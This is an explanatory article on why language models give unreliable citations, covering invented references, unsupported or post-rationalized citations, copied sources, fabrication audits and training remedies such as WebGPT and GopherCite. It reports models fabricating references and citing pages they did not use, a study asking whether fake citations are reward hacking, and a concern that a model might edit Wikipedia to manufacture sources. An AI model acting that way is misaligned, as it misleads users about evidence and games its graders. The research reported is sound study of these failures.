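# Citation training, search tools and retrieval as remedies for unreliable source attributions by language models

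## What a source attribution is and how it can fail

A source attribution is the link a language model's answer makes between a claim and the source that supposedly supports it. Readers see it as a citation, which can be a bracketed number, a web link, a reference or a quotation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often produce wrong citations. Verma recounts in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) that a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can catch that kind of error by looking up the case, but most other kinds take more work to catch.

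Suppose a chatbot writes, "Morvatide cut deaths among patients with heart failure by 12%", and links to an article in a medical journal. The drug, the figure and the link are fictitious. A reader judging this citation has five questions to ask. Does the source exist? Is it on the topic? Does it support the exact claim? Did the model use it in writing the sentence? If the answer cites other sources, is this one independent of them? The questions get harder to answer roughly in that order, and a citation can pass any one of them but fail the next.

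### From a dead link to the wrong number

When a cited link leads to an error page, either the article never existed or it has since gone offline, and the two faults need different repairs. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. They tested ten systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search and the research agents of OpenAI and Google. Between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses, depending on the system, were dead and missing from the archive. The archive misses some real pages, so this method would count any of those that later went offline as invented.

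A reference without a link needs a different rule. Under the instructions in *CiteAnchor* (2026), a work on detecting invented references, a reference is fake if its title is plausible but nobody wrote it, or if its title is real but credited to people who did not write it. A year that is off by one or two, or a missing page number, counts only as a minor error. Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports a fabrication rate of 35.3% for the five tested models released in 2026. Only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every bibliographic detail, and about a third were neither invented nor fully correct.

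A citation can also link to a real source on an unrelated topic, which makes it useless as support. Because this failure is comparatively rare in current systems, a set of citations can look better than it is. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant to the topic, and whether it supported the facts. GPT-5.4's links all worked, and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of its citations passed the factual check. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on that check, at 76.8%. The standard was strict, because the language model that did the grading failed claims with uncertain support as well as those with none.

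A cited page can be relevant and still not support the claim. In the example, the article might really be about morvatide and heart failure, but report a 12% fall in hospital admissions, not deaths. Or deaths might have fallen by 12%, but only among patients under 60. A hurried reader who searches the page for "12%" will find it and assume the claim is supported. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, found this kind of error in 47 of 53 unsupported claims, where the number existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. One "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log entry showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

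A cited page can also be on topic but directly contradict the claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted such an error to test automatic graders. Their sentence described the Taylor series, a tool of calculus, as a finite sum, and linked to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Verma reproduces an unplanted error from a court filing, which attributed a quotation about lawyers' "nondelegable" duty to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case is real and the reference to it is accurate, but the opinion does not contain the quoted words.

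Models are poor at detecting this difference. Verma altered genuine legal citations and asked 14 configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the errors. They caught 93–100% of the errors when the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% in court opinions when it pointed to the wrong page of the right case. They missed the rest because the cited page dealt with the right subject.

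A source can support a claim without containing it word for word. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed testing support by putting "According to" and the source in front of the sentence and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The Wikipedia paragraph behind it gives only his date of birth, February 1943, and the release date, November 1968. A hearer can do the subtraction, so the claim passes. "According to this article, morvatide cut deaths by 12%" does not pass if the article is about admissions. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, a source that backs part of a sentence and doesn't address the rest counts as partial support.

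### Answers from memory and answers from documents

Even if the article passes that test too, the model may have got its 12% from somewhere else. To understand how, we need to know where a model's words come from.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it by next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, to make the token that really came next more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. When its input contains only the user's question, everything in the answer comes from the parameters, which is called answering from memory. The model writes a reference the same way it writes any other phrase, producing a surname, then a plausible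 title, then a journal, without looking anything up.

Alternatively, a system can put documents into the model's input, so that its next tokens can depend on their wording. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches passages and gives them to the model with the question. Other systems let the model issue tool calls (requests to outside software to run a search or open a page) while it writes. Others find sources after the answer is written. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that fetching documents first was the most common approach, with 73 papers.

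A chatbot with a search tool does not always use it. In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled systems. Google's Gemini produced 34% of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 24%, without explicitly fetching any online content.

A model can answer from memory even when the right page is in its input. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document in the input states that it is Berlin, and another mentions Berlin's night-life. The model could take the answer from the first document and cite it, or it could produce "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The two outputs would be identical. If the matching is shallow enough,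 the model may cite the night-life document instead, and the output looks wrong only in that case.

Wallat and colleagues call this habit post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The last condition is the hard one to test, because the text alone does not show how the answer came about. Khan and Bhuyan observed this habit in experiments for *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). After they pasted four words of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answer into a passage, the model cited that passage for 9% to 15% of its claims on Wikipedia-based questions.

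Even when a cited page supports the claim, it matters whether the answer came from that page. Most of the value of a citation lies in not having to check every one, and a reader who skips the check is assuming that the answer came from the page. The distinction perhaps matters less to a reader who opens the link and checks. But Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be hard enough that checking support is itself unreliable, and in those cases it helps to know how the answer was produced.

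### Several links, one source

Suppose the chatbot adds two more links to the morvatide sentence, both to newspaper stories. Both stories exist, concern the drug, give the 12% figure for deaths and contributed to the answer. If both newspapers relied on the journal's press release, the reader still has only one piece of evidence, although there appear to be three.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call the common origin an evidence root. They examined 256 runs of Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, all selected because the final answer was correct. In 33.2% of them, the assistant had cited several addresses that traced back to too few independent roots. The rate could be quite different for other services, but any system that searches the web can make the same mistake.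 Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of a piece in another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

Repeated copies of a report can make a language model more likely to accept a false claim. In an experiment with false claims about invented people, Metales and colleagues showed models either one report of a claim or three identical reprints under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the false claims with one report and 71% with three. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that the reports were reprints of a single wire story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same note, accepted none of the false claims. A stronger model can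 therefore discount copies when told that they are copies, but nobody tells it this on the open web. Comparing wording is not enough to identify copies, since the researchers' detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

Like pages, AI agents that check one another's work can share an origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents built on one model family, or searching one collection of documents, may provide much less independent information than three separate messages appear to provide.

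### Supported and true

The sentence can be false even if all five answers are yes. The morvatide trial might have been badly run, or its data faked. A model that finds the article, draws on it and cites it accurately will then repeat the article's error.

Researchers mostly choose to assess whether a source supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a statement is factual; their test takes the source as given and leaves its quality to other measures. In *CompareDR*, the grader judges whether the cited source supports the claim using only that source, then separately judges whether the claim is correct using any of the evidence supplied.

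A correct answer can also have inadequate citations. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 Yuanbao answers, all of them correct, and found the evidence insufficient in 112 because a valid citation was missing, only one source backed the main claim, or the sources were not independent. Better citations therefore do not automatically mean more accurate answers, but they let a reader trace a mistake to the page it came from.

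### Training, and what a score leaves out

Training a model to predict the next token in a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Several further stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples. To teach citation, each example might contain a question, some documents and a well-cited answer that the model learns to imitate.

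Preference training doesn't require an example answer. People or another language model pick the better of two answers, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and express them as a score. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes many answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can also come from a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer matches a known one, or from a judge model, which is a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Leung and colleagues point out that when a judge model provides the score, it is the reward model, and training will reinforce its systematic errors.

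A score that ignores whether sources are real can favour answers that cite more sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the cited work existed. It ranked the output of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, and the feature it rewarded was the number of citations. Across twelve openly available versions of models from three families, post-training was also associated with a rise in fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi does not conclude that the reward caused the rise, because models that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce references on request. Testing the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

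### Where the remedies aim

Developers have tried to repair attribution by training, by retrieval and tools, and by checking citations after the model has written them.

Retrieval and search tools address two failures, citing a source that does not exist and citing one on the wrong topic. A page that a search engine has just returned very likely exists, and the engine selected it by subject. The page's text also gives the model material to support its claims, but the model can still write a sentence that the text does not support. It can also cite something it did not fetch, as shown by the invented addresses that Rao and colleagues counted in the output of systems with search.

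Training mainly targets support, using examples or rewards that favour claims backed by their sources. A smaller line of work ties facts to document identifiers during pretraining, the initial next-token stage, so that a model answering from memory can name a source that exists. Early results suggest that use and independence improve only if the training objective includes them. Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement in faithfulness in three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers. Zhao and colleagues rewarded independent evidence and raised the average grade of Qwen3-8B's answers from 2.83 to 4.19 on a seven-step scale.

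Checking an answer after it is written can show whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A link checker can settle most questions of existence with little effort; when Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 one to use on its own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. To check support, a judge model or a person has to compare the claim with the page. A checker that sees only the finished answer cannot determine whether the model used the page. Wallat and colleagues observe that when a system writes first and looks for sources afterwards, its citations are unfaithful by design, because the sources had no part in the writing.

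## References invented from memory

Language models are bad at producing references from memory, one likely token after another. References have a very regular form, with surnames, initials, a year, a title, a journal and some numbers, and training data contain millions of examples, so a model learns the form almost perfectly. But the exact combination of details that identifies one article may occur only a few times in the data, and a wrong combination looks as plausible as the right one.

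For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek-R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles were plausible, because Kalai works on the theory of machine learning, but they were wrong, and so were the years they gave.

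Sometimes the recombination is easy to see. For *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024), Chelli, Descamps and colleagues asked Google's Bard (now Gemini) for clinical trials on shoulder injuries. In one list, four of the five titles began "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic", and Bard placed them all in the journal *Arthroscopy*.

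### Rare papers

If models guess where the training data are thin, they should do worst on papers that hardly anyone cites. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,108 papers from eight sciences. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked for its authors. Their error rate is the share of names, out of all those in the true list and the model's list combined, that appear in only one list. The error rate was above 98% for every model on papers with at most two citations. On the most cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

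The study uses citation counts as a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data, which the developers keep secret. The proxy seems reasonable, since highly cited papers appeared more often in two open training datasets that the researchers could search. Little-cited papers make up a large part of the literature. Of the 1.92 million papers from which the researchers sampled, 37% had two citations or fewer. The prompt did not allow for "I don't know", so the error rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would volunteer false names. The prompt also encouraged the models to list too many names. For papers with a single author, they listed 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

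A theorem gives part of the reason. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. They assume a calibrated model, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data − miscalibration.

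The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard statistical estimate of how much of the next batch of text will be new. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to facts missing from its training data. It can't distinguish those facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that sound just as plausible, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

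Kalai and Vempala conclude that this result does not mean models must invent references. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once in the training data. They suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many titles.

Zhong and colleagues found that papers with few citations were almost absent from the two open collections, which casts doubt on the assumption that nearly every reference appears repeatedly. Their search could miss references because of small differences in formatting, though, and GPT-4o had evidently learned something about these papers. When they showed it four author lists and asked which was correct, it scored 79% after correction for chance, even on papers with at most two citations. Its accuracy dropped when the wrong lists included a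 real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. The model could often recognise a paper's authors without being able to write out their names.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of saying they have no reference to give because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, while declining is worth zero, so a model optimised for such tests will guess. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points on average, and declining would be the better choice.

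A request for references adds to the pressure to invent them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), models were instructed to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. A model that can confidently recall only five has to break one of these instructions.

Models carry internal information that could help them decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that track whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Zhong and colleagues found something similar for papers. Qwen3-32B's internal activity just before it began to answer predicted much of the variation in papers' citation counts (R² = 0.615, against 0.13 from the title alone). Suppressing this signal in the models they examined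 led to more mistakes on papers whose authors the models otherwise named correctly.

Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from autumn 2026, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of only 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it failed to get right. The questions are not about references, so these rates do not carry over directly, but they show that a model can answer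 more questions correctly than its rivals and still guess far more often when it lacks the answer.

### Rates from 14% to 95%

Walters and Wilder (2023) published the first large count of invented references in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers like those first-year university students write, on subjects such as Stonehenge and Brexit. They then searched for all 636 references in the papers. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often a wrong date, volume or page number.

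The invented references are consistent with the idea that models recombine parts of real ones. Only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to journals that don't exist. A journal's name appears in thousands of references, so models reproduce it easily, while an article's title may appear in only a few. GPT-4 did worst on book chapters, inventing 70% of those it cited, compared with 18% of articles.

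Later audits don't show a steady decline after the drop from 55% to 18%. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 and found rates from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. Naser tested ten small and mid-sized models and reported 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, and 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It would be odd if GPT-5-mini remembered references four times as well as GPT-5. The gap probably arises because the audits asked for different things and counted them differently.

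| Audit | Models | Request | Rule for an invented reference | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, April 2023 | A short paper with at least 5 references | No real work matches, or nearly matches, both title and authors | 55% and 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, July 2023 | Trials that meet the criteria of a published review on shoulder injuries | Two of title, first author and year are wrong | 39.6%, 28.6% and 91.4% |
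| Xu and colleagues | 13 models from 2024–2025 | 10, 20 or 30 references in a field of computer science | No title found with a similarity above 90% | 14.2–94.9% |
| Naser | 10 small and mid-sized models | At least 8 papers on a topic, or 5 chosen from a supplied list | Match score below 80 out of 100 | 11.4–56.8% |

The matching rule alone can determine whether a reference counts as real or hallucinated. For example, a reference might cite a real paper with the right authors but the wrong year and one wrong word in a ten-word title. Walters and Wilder would call the paper real and record two errors. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, and their threshold tolerates a difference of a word or two in a long title. Chelli and colleagues would call the reference hallucinated if they judged the title wrong, because the year is wrong too. Naser gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the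 authors and 20 for the year. The two versions of the title share nine of eleven distinct words, which earns 49 points, and the correct authors bring the total to 69, so Naser would count the reference as hallucinated.

Most of Naser's hallucinated references were of roughly this kind. About 58% scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a model with web search check 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were real papers. Only 6% of the hallucinated references resembled nothing in the databases. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%, and Haiku 4.5's from 57% to 23%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats invented papers and real papers with corrupted details as separate failures, which would make rates easier to compare.

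The rate of invented references also varies by field. Naser cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar mental disorders. In Naser's own audit, the rate ranged from 26.6% for artificial intelligence to 50.1% for structural engineering, where much of the literature requires a journal subscription. Xu and colleagues found a wider range within computer science, from 29% in language processing to 80% in digital libraries.

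Models cite recent work less accurately than older work. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references the models they tested dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. The 2025 figure is unsurprising because the models had finished training before most of that year's papers came out. All ten models Naser tested also did worse when prompted for recent papers than for seminal ones.

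Both audits tested more than memory. Xu and colleagues switched on web search in some runs, though this had no consistent effect. Naser extracted the 69,557 references from all the responses, including those in which models picked five papers from a list of candidates. Models should invent few references when picking from a list, so the overall rates probably understate how often they invent references from memory. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini ranked first, because it wrote about half as many references as most of the other models, so a larger share of its references would have come from the lists.

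Naser also reports that no model produced a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any, and concludes that requesting citations causes models to invent them. But the instructions for those prompts told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result does not show what they would do without that instruction.

### Agreement between models

A model should repeat references it has learned well, but its guesses should vary from one attempt to the next. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, valid references recurred much more consistently than invented ones, and the most frequent were famous papers, such as those that introduced NeRF, a computer graphics method, and U-Net, an image analysis method.

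Naser used the same idea as a filter. Of the titles that only one of the ten models produced, 16.5% matched a real publication. The share was 87.4% for titles that two models produced and 95.6% for titles that three or more produced. Repeating a prompt to a single model also helps. Titles that appeared in one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, while titles that appeared in at least two were real 88.9% of the time.

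These figures probably overstate how well the filter works. Models that choose from the same list of real papers will often agree, and nearly all their choices will exist, so the candidate lists could have raised the match rate for agreed titles. The direction of the effect is credible, because Xu and colleagues found it without such lists, but its size is uncertain.

The filter also discards real papers that only one model recalls. It keeps the papers that many models have learned, which are mostly famous, so it gives little help to a researcher who needs an obscure study. The models are not independent of each other either. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same family, overlapped in their titles far more than most pairs did. Agreement between models also won't filter out an error that is common in the training data. For example, several models could easily have learned an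 invalid reference to a 2020 paper called "Augmix", which Xu and colleagues found in 16 conference papers and which had 220 citations on Google Scholar.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors could catch invented references by looking up each one before they publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many they miss, using 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a library of journal articles.

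They searched for each title in two large catalogues and found 95.1% of them. After a language model had removed non-academic sources and repaired titles that the software had misread, 1.54% still had no match. They searched for these in Google Scholar and classified any they still couldn't find as "unmatched".

An unmatched reference can still be real, because catalogues have gaps and software makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references from conferences on AI and computer security, and their software flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing those by hand and found that 1,301 were genuine publications.

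The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues treated that earlier level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, they would estimate that 0.4% of references are hallucinated.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. That came to about 12,700 invented references a month, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 146,932 for the whole of 2025. Their data stop in August, so the annual figure assumes the trend continued. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the count was evidently scaled up from the sample.

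Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept some chatbot suggestions without checking them, rather than that a few papers are wholly machine-written. When an invented reference names a real scientist, that person has on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Recombination would produce this, because prolific authors' names appear most often in training data.

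Screening stops few invented references. The arXiv moderators reject papers containing them disproportionately often, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions still get through. Moderators do not set out to check reference lists, which may explain this. Journals also miss most of them. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

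Subtracting a baseline removes any error that stays constant over time, so the method can show that non-existent references have increased and roughly by how much, but not which ones are invented. It also attributes the whole increase to language models, which is right only if ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. If catalogues had fallen behind, or authors had begun to cite more obscure sources, the estimate would be too high. The excess is larger in subfields, and in individual papers, whose abstracts show more signs of machine-assisted writing, which is good evidence that such changes are not the main explanation.

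In Xu and colleagues' hand-checked figures, the share of conference papers with at least one invalid reference also rose, from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. These rates are well below what the arXiv figures would suggest, perhaps because these conferences are selective.

The method also cannot show whether a model invented a reference from memory. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that search-enabled chatbots and research agents may have contributed. This is possible, since Rao and colleagues found invented web addresses in the output of such systems.

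In other respects the count is too low. It covers only titles that do not exist, so it misses real titles listed with the wrong authors and real papers that do not support the claim. It also excludes any title that several papers have cited according to Google Scholar, so it misses an invented reference once enough authors have copied it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

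## Training models to search and quote, from 2021

A model that can open a page and copy from it does not have to recall a reference token by token. OpenAI trained such a model, WebGPT, in 2021, and DeepMind followed with GopherCite in 2022. Both companies wanted quotations partly to help the people who grade answers during training. Graders can check whether a quoted passage supports a claim mostly by reading carefully, but judging whether the claim is true can take expertise and a lot of searching.

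### WebGPT's text browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, since the model could only read and write text. At each step the model receives the question, the visible part of the current page, a list of its past actions, the quotations it has saved and the number of actions left. It has no other memory of earlier steps. It replies with one command to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop.

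One of their example questions is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. After four actions, the log lists a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quotation about crows giving gifts to humans, and a return to the search results, with 96 actions left.

To quote a page, the model writes out a passage, and the software searches the current page for it, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. The software saves the passage, with the page's title and domain, only if it finds a match, so an invented quotation never reaches the list of references.

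When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved quotations and writes an answer with numbered citations. The software does not check whether the answer follows from the quotations. Nakano and colleagues report that the remaining factual errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, rather than wild inventions.

The citations can also make the evidence look broader than it is. One sample answer, to a randomly chosen question about why some words count as "bad", lists five quotations from three websites, but its three citation markers all point to passages from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

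### Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-64

GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so the researchers hired 56 contractors to answer questions using a graphical version of the browser. The contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations taught the model to browse and answer as the contractors had.

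Imitation alone is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates, so the contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with their quotations. They were told to count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, without doing their own research. Unsupported information was to count most heavily against an answer. But training used only the overall verdict on each pair, so the reward model could learn only indirectly that support mattered. The verdicts were also noisy, since two contractors agreed only 73% of the time.

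The difference between two answers' reward scores, *r*, gives the predicted chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues first used these scores for reinforcement learning. In 58% of comparisons, contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model that had only imitated demonstrations. A simpler method did better. The imitation model answered each question 64 times, browsing afresh each time, and the researchers kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred these answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

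The researchers suggest that making many attempts lets the system visit more websites and judge them with hindsight, and that reinforcement learning more easily exploits mistakes in the reward model. However, generating 64 answers to every question takes more computation. Developers of search agents began returning to reinforcement learning in 2025.

The best version, with 175 billion parameters and 64 attempts, beat the contractors' own answers in 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%. The first figure is more relevant to citation because the graders could see the quotations. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all citations and hired new graders with only brief instructions.

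They also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues give this as an example of the model relying on an unreliable source.

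WebGPT's developers also warn that their training rewards references that contractors find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and expected the problem to be worse in more capable models. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. WebGPT could not do this because its browser only allowed it to search and follow existing links.

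### GopherCite's forced quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which sends the user's question to Google unchanged rather than browsing the web. The model, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, receives long extracts from the results and has to find a passage that supports its answer.

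The model writes the claim, the document's title and the quotation as a single string, with fixed punctuation around each part. Once the quotation begins, the software restricts the model to tokens that reproduce text in the retrieved documents. If the morvatide article contains "hospital admissions fell by 12%", the model can copy those words but cannot change "admissions" to "deaths" inside the quotation. It can still write "deaths" in the claim. Without the restriction, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of fine-tuning.

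Since the claim comes first, the probability of the whole string splits into two parts:

P(claim, quotation | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quotation | claim, question, documents)

The documents are in the model's input throughout, so they can influence the claim. But the model writes the claim first and then selects a quotation to fit it, and Menick and colleagues do not try to ensure that the quotation shows why the model made the claim.

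To avoid the cost of written demonstrations, they gave Gopher a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers. Contractors picked out about 5,000 good ones for fine-tuning. The contractors judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they knew the answer was false or needed any further information, they had to mark it unsupported.

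An answer can pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. The raters found this supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. When asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a plausible answer, but it was not supported because the quoted lines contain no date.

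The raters also chose the better answer in each pair, and 33,242 of these pairs were used to train a reward model. The model received the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the document, because users would also be shown only those two things. It therefore could not detect when the surrounding text changed a quotation's meaning.

Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, and 121 from ELI5. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

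| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Declining about 30% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5% | – |

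With so few questions, the margins of error are six to eight points, so the gap between GopherCite's 80.0% and the human 83.5% could be due to chance. The ELI5 questions were also easier than usual to answer with a source, because the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit answer contained a link. Even so, raters who compared GopherCite's answers with those Reddit answers preferred GopherCite's only 42.9% of the time.

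Forcing Gopher to quote exactly, without any of the training, was not enough. It scored 20.7% on ELI5, compared with 42.1% when a simple program picked the passage that shared the most wording with Gopher's answer. Most of GopherCite's gains came from learning which passage to quote and from choosing among many attempts.

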